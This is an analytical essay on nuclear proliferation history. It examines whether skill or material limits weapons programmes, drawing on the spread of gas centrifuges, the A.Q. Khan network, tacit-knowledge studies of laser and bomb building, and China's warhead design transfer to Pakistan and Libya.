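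Skill seems to have been a large part of the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The 1946 consultants suggested "denaturing" uranium and plutonium by adding something that would spoil them for bombs but not for reactors. They admitted that a state could reverse the process, but expected this to take complex installations and considerable scientific and engineering skill. Their distinction between safe and dangerous material therefore depended partly on what people knew how to do. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that foreign experts could greatly speed up a weapons programme, particularly by helping to separate isotopes.

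Even a country with excellent engineers would have needed an enormous industrial effort to build Oak Ridge. With 1940s technology, producing fissile material took a great deal of capital and ordinary labour as well as skill, and a poor state would have struggled to afford it even with expert advice.

The reason HEU is scarce matters a great deal to a government trying to predict whether an embargo on equipment will stop a programme, but not to guards at a storage site, since stolen HEU is equally dangerous either way. The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and consume enormous amounts of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later made much smaller plants possible. Because a state would need to spend less on construction and electricity, its success would depend more on whether its engineers could build the machines and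 keep them running.

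## Whether the gas centrifuge made enrichment a matter of know-how

Much of the wartime effort at Oak Ridge went into gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each barrier separated so little that the gas had to pass through a great many, and the pumping took huge amounts of electricity. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *K-25 Plant* describes the diffusion plant as U-shaped, a mile long, and the largest roofed building in the world at the time.

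R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared this diffusion plant with a small centrifuge plant in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). The diffusion plant covered 44 acres and employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would have fitted into a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

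The comparison is a little unfair, because the wartime government wanted as much material as it could get, not just enough for one bomb a year. But US analysts had reached a similar view by 1960. In a report that the National Security Archive published in 2012, Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of power. A diffusion plant would need hundreds or even thousands.

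A small plant is also easier to hide. Wood and colleagues note that a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building and uses about as much electricity per unit of floor area as a food-service business. They conclude that outsiders have no practical way to detect a secret plant unless they already know where to look. The centrifuge therefore weakened two of the reasons for treating material as the main barrier, which were that enrichment plants were large and easy to see.

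### The method the Manhattan Project abandoned

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had separated isotopes of chlorine with a centrifuge by 1934. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) reports that in 1941 the US government allocated nearly four times as much money to his work as to gaseous diffusion. British experts were sceptical that year because the method needed a precision that engineers had achieved only in a laboratory instrument. An American scientific committee nevertheless judged the centrifuge practical and further advanced than diffusion, according to an official history on the website of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. But Beams's machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

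Prisoners in the Soviet Union developed a simple, reliable gas centrifuge by the early 1950s. They included Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had worked on radar and propellers for the German air force before the Soviets captured him and sent him to a camp for people with technical skills. In an earlier article that Wellerstein discusses, Kemp argues that all the engineering solutions they used predated the Manhattan Project, and that most dated from around 1900. If so, the United States could have had a working centrifuge during the war.

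The American failure is good evidence that money and equipment were not enough. Beams was the country's leading expert and had generous funding, but he did not find a design that worked. The Manhattan Project tended to give each method to a single laboratory, and Wellerstein suggests this may have contributed, since nobody else was trying a different approach. The solution may also look easier in hindsight than it was. The centrifuge expert Houston Wood recalled "problems of great difficulty" in *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, Electricity Forum's profile of Zippe.

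### How the technology spread

The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. US officials brought him to Washington the next year for a full briefing, and in 1958 recruited him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had failed. Much of this work was apparently unclassified. Carrigan writes that a 1960 report by Zippe later helped Iraq's centrifuge scientists, so Zippe could convey some of what he knew in writing.

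The US government then paid Union Carbide to find out how hard the technology was to master. In February 1960 the company had reported no sign that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together. According to Kemp, as summarised by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and operate a working cascade in 15 months. They started from the Soviet design and worked for an experienced enrichment contractor, so they were not typical beginners, but the team was still tiny compared with the workforce at Oak Ridge.

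Washington was by then trying to make centrifuge research secret. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached a "gentlemen's agreement" in 1960–61 to classify new research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the agreement would work but thought it "worth trying". British experts warned that enough information was already public for a state to build inefficient centrifuges that could still produce HEU.

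US officials gave few people access to centrifuge information. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with more than 500,000 for information on nuclear weapons. However, the British, Dutch and German governments all wanted centrifuges for commercial reasons, and their industries had to employ people who understood them. In 1971, partners from the three countries founded Urenco to sell enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

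The most damaging leak came from inside this consortium. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India tested its nuclear device in 1974. Wood and colleagues write that the test prompted Khan to copy centrifuge blueprints for Pakistan. After returning home, he used the designs and his contacts in Europe to build the plant that made the HEU for Pakistan's first bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

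Pakistan used stolen drawings to build its enrichment plant, but Burr stresses that espionage was not enough, since Khan and his associates also needed secret purchasing networks to obtain equipment. Khan had worked in the industry and knew people who could supply the equipment. Because Pakistan gained the designs, the equipment and a trained specialist together, its success does not show which of them mattered most.

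Khan's career fits a pattern that Carrigan found in almost every successful programme. States send their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and bring them home. They rarely recruit foreign weapons scientists for important work. Carrigan criticises the United States and Russia for worrying in the 1990s about which experts might leave Russia while doing little to monitor who went there to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

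### What American analysts thought know-how was worth

In 1960, Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to produce HEU with centrifuges. It revised the estimates in 1964, after its own team had built centrifuges. The 1964 study is especially useful because it gives separate estimates for countries with and without knowledge of the American work.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
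|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | About 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By the 1964 estimates, knowing about the American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two. That is a large saving, but even with this knowledge an industrial country would need five years. The analysts also lengthened their estimates for countries working alone, which suggests that building the machines had not convinced them the job was easy for everyone.

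These were forecasts, and it is unclear from the published summary how much of the "technical knowledge" could have come from documents. The forecasts also date from a time when many countries had little industry. Egypt and Brazil have far more engineers and machine shops now than in 1964, but a basic centrifuge is no harder to make than it was. Kemp later based his argument on this difference.

### Kemp's study of twenty countries

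In Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the central claim is that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could deny it. Kemp based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret US and British studies. The research also included interviews with technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran, as Kemp explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. (That interview gives the number of programmes as 21.)

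Kemp looked at the resources each programme had used and whether it had received foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries obtained centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now match. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports Kemp's finding that thirteen of the twenty managed without foreign help and that several others could have done so. The two groups may include different countries, since a small programme can still receive help.

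In Kemp's view, limited access to technology held states back until the 1970s and 1980s, when it stopped being an obstacle. Some are still held back because a government "must know how to run a research and development program". Kemp named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose political and bureaucratic institutions had got in the way.

If most states could build centrifuges, the small number of nuclear powers needs another explanation. Kemp points out that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed the technology but never made weapons. He thinks most states value good economic and political relations more than a bomb, particularly if nobody is threatening them. He therefore wants governments to rely less on controlling supply and to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the bomb a source of shame instead of prestige.

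Kemp accepts that export controls help to keep advanced centrifuges from spreading and to restrict other routes to a bomb, and he does not propose abolishing them. In 2008 he and his co-authors called producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon. This is compatible with his argument about centrifuges, because the hardest step can still be within most states' abilities.

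### From a working machine to a working plant

A country that has made a few good centrifuges must still make many more, connect them and keep them running together before it has fissile material. Union Carbide's analysts expected this work to take an important part of the time needed for a plant. Kemp's fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges, but some never sought a bomb, so their histories don't show how long they would have taken to produce enough HEU for one.

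Iran took much longer than Union Carbide's team. Wood and colleagues report that Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade in April 2006. That cascade produced tiny quantities of low enriched uranium. Iran's agreement to suspend enrichment, which lasted from November 2003 to January 2006, explains only part of the 19-year gap. It is unclear how hard the government was pushing before then. But having designs and parts did not make the programme quick.

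Carrigan reports that a significant number of Iran's centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves, although the engineers had the necessary materials and plenty of information about how to build the machines. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small mistake in how technicians handled parts during assembly, which an experienced colleague could have quickly pointed out.

Carrigan uses the episode to show the importance of tacit knowledge, and it does show that Iran's information was incomplete. But the engineers found the answer without a teacher, after breaking some machines and probably losing a few weeks. One such mistake would barely slow a programme, but a long series might account for years of delay, especially if managers were slow to notice that something was wrong. Iran's experience therefore supports Kemp's view that states can learn the work for themselves,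 but it also suggests that a capability "within reach" can still be many years away.

Sagan reproduced an average of 14 years for centrifuge programmes. This figure supports the same conclusion, although it can't show how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

Kemp's findings are also hard to generalize because his sample consists mostly of countries that succeeded, some of which, like Sweden and Italy, had strong engineering industries. A small team in such a country can order a precision part from a nearby workshop or ask a university for help with a calculation, and its budget would not include the cost of creating either institution. A poorer state could assemble a team of the same size but might lack those workshops and universities. Kemp's answer is that today's developing countries have caught up with what a 1960s centrifuge requires. That is plausible for many of them, but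 the record of twenty countries cannot establish it for "nearly all states."

### What export controls can still do

Other scholars think supply has mattered a great deal. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, used data on sensitive nuclear transfers to show that states were more likely to produce nuclear weapons if foreign assistance or their own industry made them better able to. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that fewer countries can get what they need when suppliers act as a cartel. In her account, the development of this market explains why there are nine nuclear powers rather than the twenty-five or more that some analysts predicted.

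Gheorghe argues in *Market of Doom* that China, India and Israel succeeded by exploiting competition between suppliers before 1975, while latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq met coordinated restrictions. The dates of several programmes fit this account. But India and Israel used plutonium, and foreign help may matter more with a reactor than with a centrifuge. Evidence that controls worked against reactors and reprocessing plants does not refute Kemp, who agrees that they are useful there.

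Pakistan is a poor test of whether controls on centrifuges can work. Khan's network bought much of what it needed abroad, but the National Security Archive describes the American and allied effort to stop Pakistan as half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. A more determined embargo might have delayed Pakistan by several more years.

Kemp accepts that controls slow a state down. Jenkins explains that they force it to develop centrifuges for itself and work through the inevitable faults. Controls can therefore be useful even if Kemp is right that they cannot stop a determined government. Jenkins counted nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given them up by choice or persuasion well short of a weapon. The tally seems to leave out North Korea, which joined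 the treaty and later built a bomb. Even so, it suggests that delay gives governments time to change their minds. An embargo that delays a programme by five years also gives diplomats that much longer to work on the motives that Kemp considers decisive.

### When modest skill yields material

The dispute over whether material or know-how limits the spread of nuclear weapons made most sense when enrichment required a plant like Oak Ridge, whose cost was a barrier however good a state's engineers were. With centrifuges, whether a state can turn natural uranium into HEU depends mainly on whether it can make the machines and run them. If Kemp is right that this takes only modest skill, know-how and material are no longer rival explanations, because a state that has the skill can make the material.

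The imaginary programme spent two years building an enrichment plant and eight learning to run it. The centrifuge would mainly shorten the building. Kemp's argument implies that the learning now takes less time too, but Iran's experience is a reason to doubt that this is true everywhere. If the critics are right and the learning still takes a decade, a shortage of know-how makes fissile material scarce.

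## Tacit knowledge and the failure of simple copying

If a lack of know-how caused much of Iran's long delay in getting centrifuges to work, its engineers must have lacked something that was not in their blueprints. Sociologists who study tacit knowledge have collected cases in which capable people had a good description of a device and still struggled to build it. These cases include the first Soviet and British atomic bombs, which both began as copies of an American one.

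The chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Polanyi had a political motive for developing this idea. Dennis writes that Polanyi feared state control of science, which he had seen in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. If much of what researchers know is personal, officials who have never done research cannot manage it.

### Learning to build a laser

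The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge comes from a study of laser builders. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories set about building their own. The job was fairly small. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

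Several groups tried to build the laser from journal articles and internal reports, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful laboratory had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

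Collins later explained one cause of these failures in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram showed a lead running from a large, heavy component to the top of the laser. People who had only the diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the component close to the laser and built similar frames.

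Even a visit did not guarantee success, because the experienced laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, and a laboratory that tried found it impossible. But a second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

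Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they infer it from failures like these. They compare groups with the same written information and similar equipment. If only the groups that also spent time with experienced builders succeed, they probably learned something from the builders that the documents lacked. The laser was a good subject because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, which left no doubt about whether it worked.

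Documents can also be deliberately incomplete. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove the work was done, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Several British scientists saw the other laboratories as competitors, and would answer a visitor's questions truthfully without volunteering anything useful. Some of what the builders lacked was therefore information that someone had withheld. Once somebody had noticed that the length of the lead mattered, they could have passed that on in a single sentence.

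Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as swimming, and collective knowledge comes from belonging to a group, as fluency in a language does. Relational knowledge is tacit only because of particular circumstances, and it includes secrets, as the sociologist Michael Lynch (2013) explains in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*. The difference matters for proliferation because a better document, or one engineer willing to talk, could supply a missing instruction in minutes, but a machinist's skill takes practice.

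### The Soviet and British copies

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the same reasoning to the bomb and also asks whether the world could lose the ability to make one. If written information were enough, a state with the necessary fissile material and a detailed description of a working weapon should be able to copy the weapon easily. If tacit knowledge mattered, the state would have to repeat much of the original work. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), examines two attempts to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945.

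The Soviet Union copied the American bomb from a description, without the people who had built it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the bomb, including a diagram. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided with a few trusted colleagues that copying it would be safer than relying on their own design. They first tested a bomb in 1949, four years after receiving Fuchs's account.

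Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he first asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Engineering caused the most trouble. The physicists had little experience of industrial production, and in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of the engineering work.

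Khariton had an obvious reason to play down what spies contributed. A careful team would also have checked stolen information before basing a national programme on it, so repeating the experiments does not prove the description was inadequate. The documents clearly saved some effort. Together with the Smyth Report, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer methods in parallel than the Americans had.

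Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. The US Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had to leave their written records behind, so the returning scientists compiled a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part of the project, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy".

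In 1944, British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The final weapon was also not an exact copy, because the British changed the design twice. The changes began with a safety concern about assembling the bomb in flight, so they are weak evidence that the British lacked the skill to reproduce the original.

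The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Staff who had worked with an earlier successful team | Began by copying a known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence that it did |
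| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

Factors other than personal contact clearly mattered. Britain had former bomb designers, yet it took as long as France, which had none and apparently no design to copy, and longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, whereas British government bodies with different priorities were reluctant to release skilled staff. All five countries also had to produce their own fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the dates cannot be used to work out how long the design work alone would have taken.

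The kinds of problems these teams met are better evidence than how long they took. Both the Soviet and British teams knew what the finished bomb should be like, but had to work out for themselves how to make many of its parts. It is less certain that the missing knowledge was tacit, since MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of it may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists had not learned.

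### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s, the designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which contained decades of physics and test results. If explicit knowledge could be sufficient anywhere, it would probably be there.

Nuclear weapon designers considered a prediction of explosive yield "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it, and sometimes they could not explain why a weapon had fallen short. They decided which parts of a computer program to trust by using what they called judgment, which they had developed by working with senior colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

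This judgment took a long time to acquire. According to the interviews, a recruit who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

Some of these people had a stake in the answer, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and designers who opposed it could argue that judgment would decay without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to claim that their programs were enough.

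The interviews are a poorer guide to what a new nuclear state would need. Most of the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons in which small errors could ruin the result, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that larger, more basic designs tolerate more error. The Manhattan Project took three years, and nobody on it had designed a nuclear weapon before, so a state that wants a crude first bomb does not have to wait ten years for a fully trained designer.

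### Livermore's first tests

The Soviet and British programs had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, which makes it hard to judge how difficult the design alone was. The Livermore laboratory is a clearer case because it could draw on the national stockpile when it opened in September 1952 as a second US weapons laboratory. Its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but only a small minority of these people had designed a nuclear weapon before.

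Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos had already photographed the embarrassing result. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

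Dennis takes the failures as evidence that well-trained people with full access to secret documents can still lack the skill to make a weapon. But he also notes that Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials quite unlike those of Los Alamos. Its staff never tried to copy a known bomb. Their experience shows that newcomers could not judge an unproven weapon from documents about proven ones. It also supports the Livermore reviewers who in 1967 doubted the predictions of the three young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

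As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, however, every other country's first test succeeded, although most of the teams had no contact with experienced designers. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their argument. These teams were cautious and took their time, and they did better at the first attempt than an ambitious team that had Los Alamos's files.

### Skill spread over many trades

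According to the sociologist Benjamin Sims, the crucial skill is spread over many trades, and coordinating them is a skill of its own. His account corrects the impression, which the interviews can give, that the skill belongs to a few dozen designers.

Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence fits this account. Machinists had to make parts more accurate than a drawing could guarantee, and engineers found no instrument as good as the human eye for one inspection task. In the late 1980s, factories sent Livermore about 150 to 200 queries a month for each type of weapon, many about nicked or scratched parts, and designers decided whether the damage mattered. The factories and the laboratory needed a reliable way to consult each other, because machinists could not know how a scratch would affect the explosion and designers could not make the parts themselves.

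The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated how many kinds of specialists they would need. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The laboratory even hired an entomologist, because biologists were used to handling tiny samples.

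If skill is this widely spread, recruiting one foreign expert will bring in only a small part of it. Even Britain's twenty or so veterans of Los Alamos had large gaps in what they knew. An outside government that wants to slow a programme may also achieve little by removing one expert, unless that person keeps the teams working together.

Many of the trades used in nuclear weapons work also exist outside it, and a country with people trained in them has less to learn than one that starts with only a set of drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the nuclear power industry teaches people to handle and machine nuclear materials, and that conventional arms makers and mining companies employ explosives specialists. Khariton had worked on conventional explosives during the war. Carrigan reports that five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United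 States, mostly in peaceful technology. Dennis writes that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned electronics by building amateur radios.

### How long the delay lasts

Dennis calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The history of the first five nuclear powers supports this view. All five built a bomb within about ten years, and the Soviet Union, France and China did so without anyone who had previously helped to design a successful one. Engineers in those three countries developed the necessary skills for themselves, so the skills do not have to pass from person to person.

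The laser builders might have done the same. Collins acknowledged that a laboratory could reinvent the device without even reading about it, and noted that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

The delay probably also shrinks as manufacturers build skills into equipment, as they did with the polymerase chain reaction. Dennis gives the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, as another example. In the 1930s its inventor's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers about it, but groups elsewhere often could not build one without someone who had trained there. Companies can now buy an accelerator for industrial use. At Los Alamos, a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, used hand-operated machines to do weeks of calculations that an ordinary computer would now finish almost at once. A new programme would therefore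 have less to work out for itself than the programmes of the 1940s did.

Analysts can also use "tacit knowledge" as a label for whatever went wrong. If a copy fails, they can say the team lacked it, and if the copy succeeds, they can say the team reinvented it, so no result would count against the theory. People also apply the term loosely, as with the Iranian assembly mistake, which one line in a manual could have prevented. Lynch adds that people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically, for example to protect a profession's independence. Polanyi used it against state planning of science, and some weapons designers used it against a test ban. They may still have been right, but this strategic use is a reason to ask for specific evidence.

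A claim about tacit knowledge is useful only if it identifies in advance which skill a team lacks and roughly how long the team would need to acquire it. Union Carbide's 1964 centrifuge estimates came close, but they did not distinguish between what a country could learn from documents and what it would have to learn from people.

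## The Chinese warhead design sold by the A.Q. Khan network

The same documents describing a Chinese nuclear warhead reached Pakistan in the early 1980s and Libya about twenty years later, which allows a rough comparison of how much written knowledge helps different states. Pakistan had its own engineers and an enrichment programme. It also received lectures from Chinese experts and, by several accounts, enough Chinese HEU for two bombs. Libya had almost none of this.

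### What China gave Pakistan

The most detailed account comes from A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge laboratory. In December 2003, fearing that his government would make him a scapegoat for selling nuclear technology abroad, he wrote to his wife and told her to pass the details to journalists. In *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, he wrote that China had given Pakistan drawings of a nuclear weapon, 50 kg of enriched uranium, and 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. He said a third of the hexafluoride was already slightly enriched.

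Khan gave more detail in other statements. Smith and Warrick reported in 2009, in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, that a Pakistani military aircraft had collected the HEU from the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982. According to the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, Khan traced the deal to a 1976 visit to Beijing, when he told Chinese weapons officials how centrifuges could help their lagging enrichment programme. By Khan's count, Pakistan later sent China 135 planeloads of equipment, and teams from each country spent weeks at a time in the other. Even China, an established nuclear power, apparently wanted experienced people as well as the machines.

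Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked on nuclear policy, dates the transfer to 1981 in his book *Eating Grass*. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (Milan, 2017) quotes him as explaining that Israel had just bombed an Iraqi reactor and some of Pakistan's centrifuges had crashed. General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, realised an attack or a natural disaster could cripple the programme, so he sent A.Q. Khan and a general to ask China for bomb-grade material and a design.

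A.Q. Khan is a poor witness. Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, point out that he reportedly wrote one statement under intense pressure to defend himself and shift the blame, and later dismissed a newspaper article based on it as a "pack of lies". Khan also repeated a North Korean official's story that the Soviet Union gave North Korea 200 kg of plutonium in the mid-1950s. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955, and concluded that the story was not credible. The brigadier's book adds less support than it seems to, because it relies partly on Khan's own accounts.

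US intelligence is better evidence than Khan's statements, since much of it predates them by twenty years. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) describes CIA records. In December 1979, the agency's analysts suspected that China was sharing weapons information with Pakistan but had no hard evidence. By January 1983, US intelligence agencies saw a "possibility" that China had provided "a fairly comprehensive package" of design information. That June, State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design weapons, according to records that the National Security Archive (2004) published.

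China denied helping Pakistan. In late 1982 its diplomats would not give US officials an "unequivocal answer" on the subject, but Premier Zhao Ziyang said publicly in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. A Chinese diplomat repeated the denial in 1989. When Khan's account appeared in the press in 2009, Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report "baseless" (Democracy Now!, *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties*, 2009).

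The papers that Libya gave up in 2003 were physical evidence of the design transfer. They included dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, according to an article by the former weapons inspector David Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein, quoted in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* on Lewis's website, Arms Control Wonk. The note-takers mocked a rival Pakistani programme, so they probably worked for Khan. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reported that the notes suggested Chinese experts had continued to advise Pakistan for several years.

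It is therefore almost certain that Pakistan received the design and some in-person teaching. The evidence that China also supplied HEU is weaker, because it comes from Khan and from officials who did not publish what they knew. But US officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the transfer for decades, and the Wisconsin Project's *A New China Syndrome* also cites official confirmation. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, quoted in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, knew of no other case in which a nuclear-armed state had given HEU to a non-nuclear one for military use.

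### From Khan's network to Libya

Libya received the design documents from Khan's smuggling network in late 2001 or early 2002, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). This is the best-supported step after the handover itself. The inspectors established the likely origin and route of most of the sensitive information by examining the documents, interviewing Libyan officials and members of the network, and obtaining information from Pakistan. The courier's identity is less clear. A European official told Warrick and Slevin that the middleman had "covered his tracks very well".

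*Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes the design as an incentive for customers to buy the network's more expensive centrifuges, and one official called it "the cherry on the sundae". If that was its purpose, Khan and his partners expected customers to pay mainly for the means of making HEU. That fits the view that a design is rarely the main obstacle to building a weapon, although a seller can also afford to give a design away because copying it costs almost nothing.

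Iraq would have seen the design as more than an extra. In 1990 a middleman who said he represented Khan offered Iraq extensive help with building nuclear weapons. Iraq's weapons programme took the offer seriously and asked about help with weapon designs, its greatest need at the time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010).

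Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and gave the documents to the IAEA. Warrick and Slevin reported that the documents arrived in two plastic shopping bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. Many were "copies of copies of copies", and a few key parts were missing. One expert who reviewed them said they were "just what you'd have on the factory floor". They thus recorded a good deal of practical detail that engineers often pass on in person. But Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the papers and did not know anything was missing.

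### What the design did for Libya and Pakistan

As far as anyone has established, Libya did nothing with the design. IAEA inspectors visited military institutes, workshops and universities and found no sign of weapons development. They concluded that Libya could not have designed or manufactured the components of a nuclear weapon.

However, Libya had the papers for only about two years and had no HEU to put in a weapon. A US official suggested that its scientists might have put off work on the design until the rest of the programme was further along. It is therefore unclear how far they would have got if they had tried, but a detailed design was of no immediate use to a state that lacked nearly everything else.

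Pakistan is a better test, because it had the people and plants to use what China gave it. Dennis, relying on news reports, argues that the gift of a design and HEU had "minimal effect" on how quickly Pakistan developed its bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. Smith and Warrick describe a "do-it-yourself kit" that "significantly speeded" the work. They appear to take this from Khan, who had helped arrange the deal and had reason to emphasise its importance.

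The dates help to show which view is more plausible. Some come from a television interview with Khan that the Federation of American Scientists summarised, and others from *Eating Grass*, as reviewed by Rajiv (2014). Two competing Pakistani organisations, Khan's laboratory and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, both carried out cold tests, which check a device without producing a nuclear explosion.

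| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Khan's laboratory first enriches uranium | Federation of American Scientists |
| 1981 or 1982 | China supplies the design and HEU | Milan; Smith and Warrick |
| Early 1983 | Khan's laboratory reaches 90% enrichment | Federation of American Scientists |
| 1983 | The Atomic Energy Commission cold-tests a device | Rajiv |
| 1984 | Khan's laboratory cold-tests a device | Rajiv |
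| December 1984 | Khan tells Zia that a weapon is ready | Federation of American Scientists |
| About 1985 | Khan's laboratory uses the Chinese HEU for two weapons | Milan |
| 1987 | Pakistan barely has one weapon | Burr |
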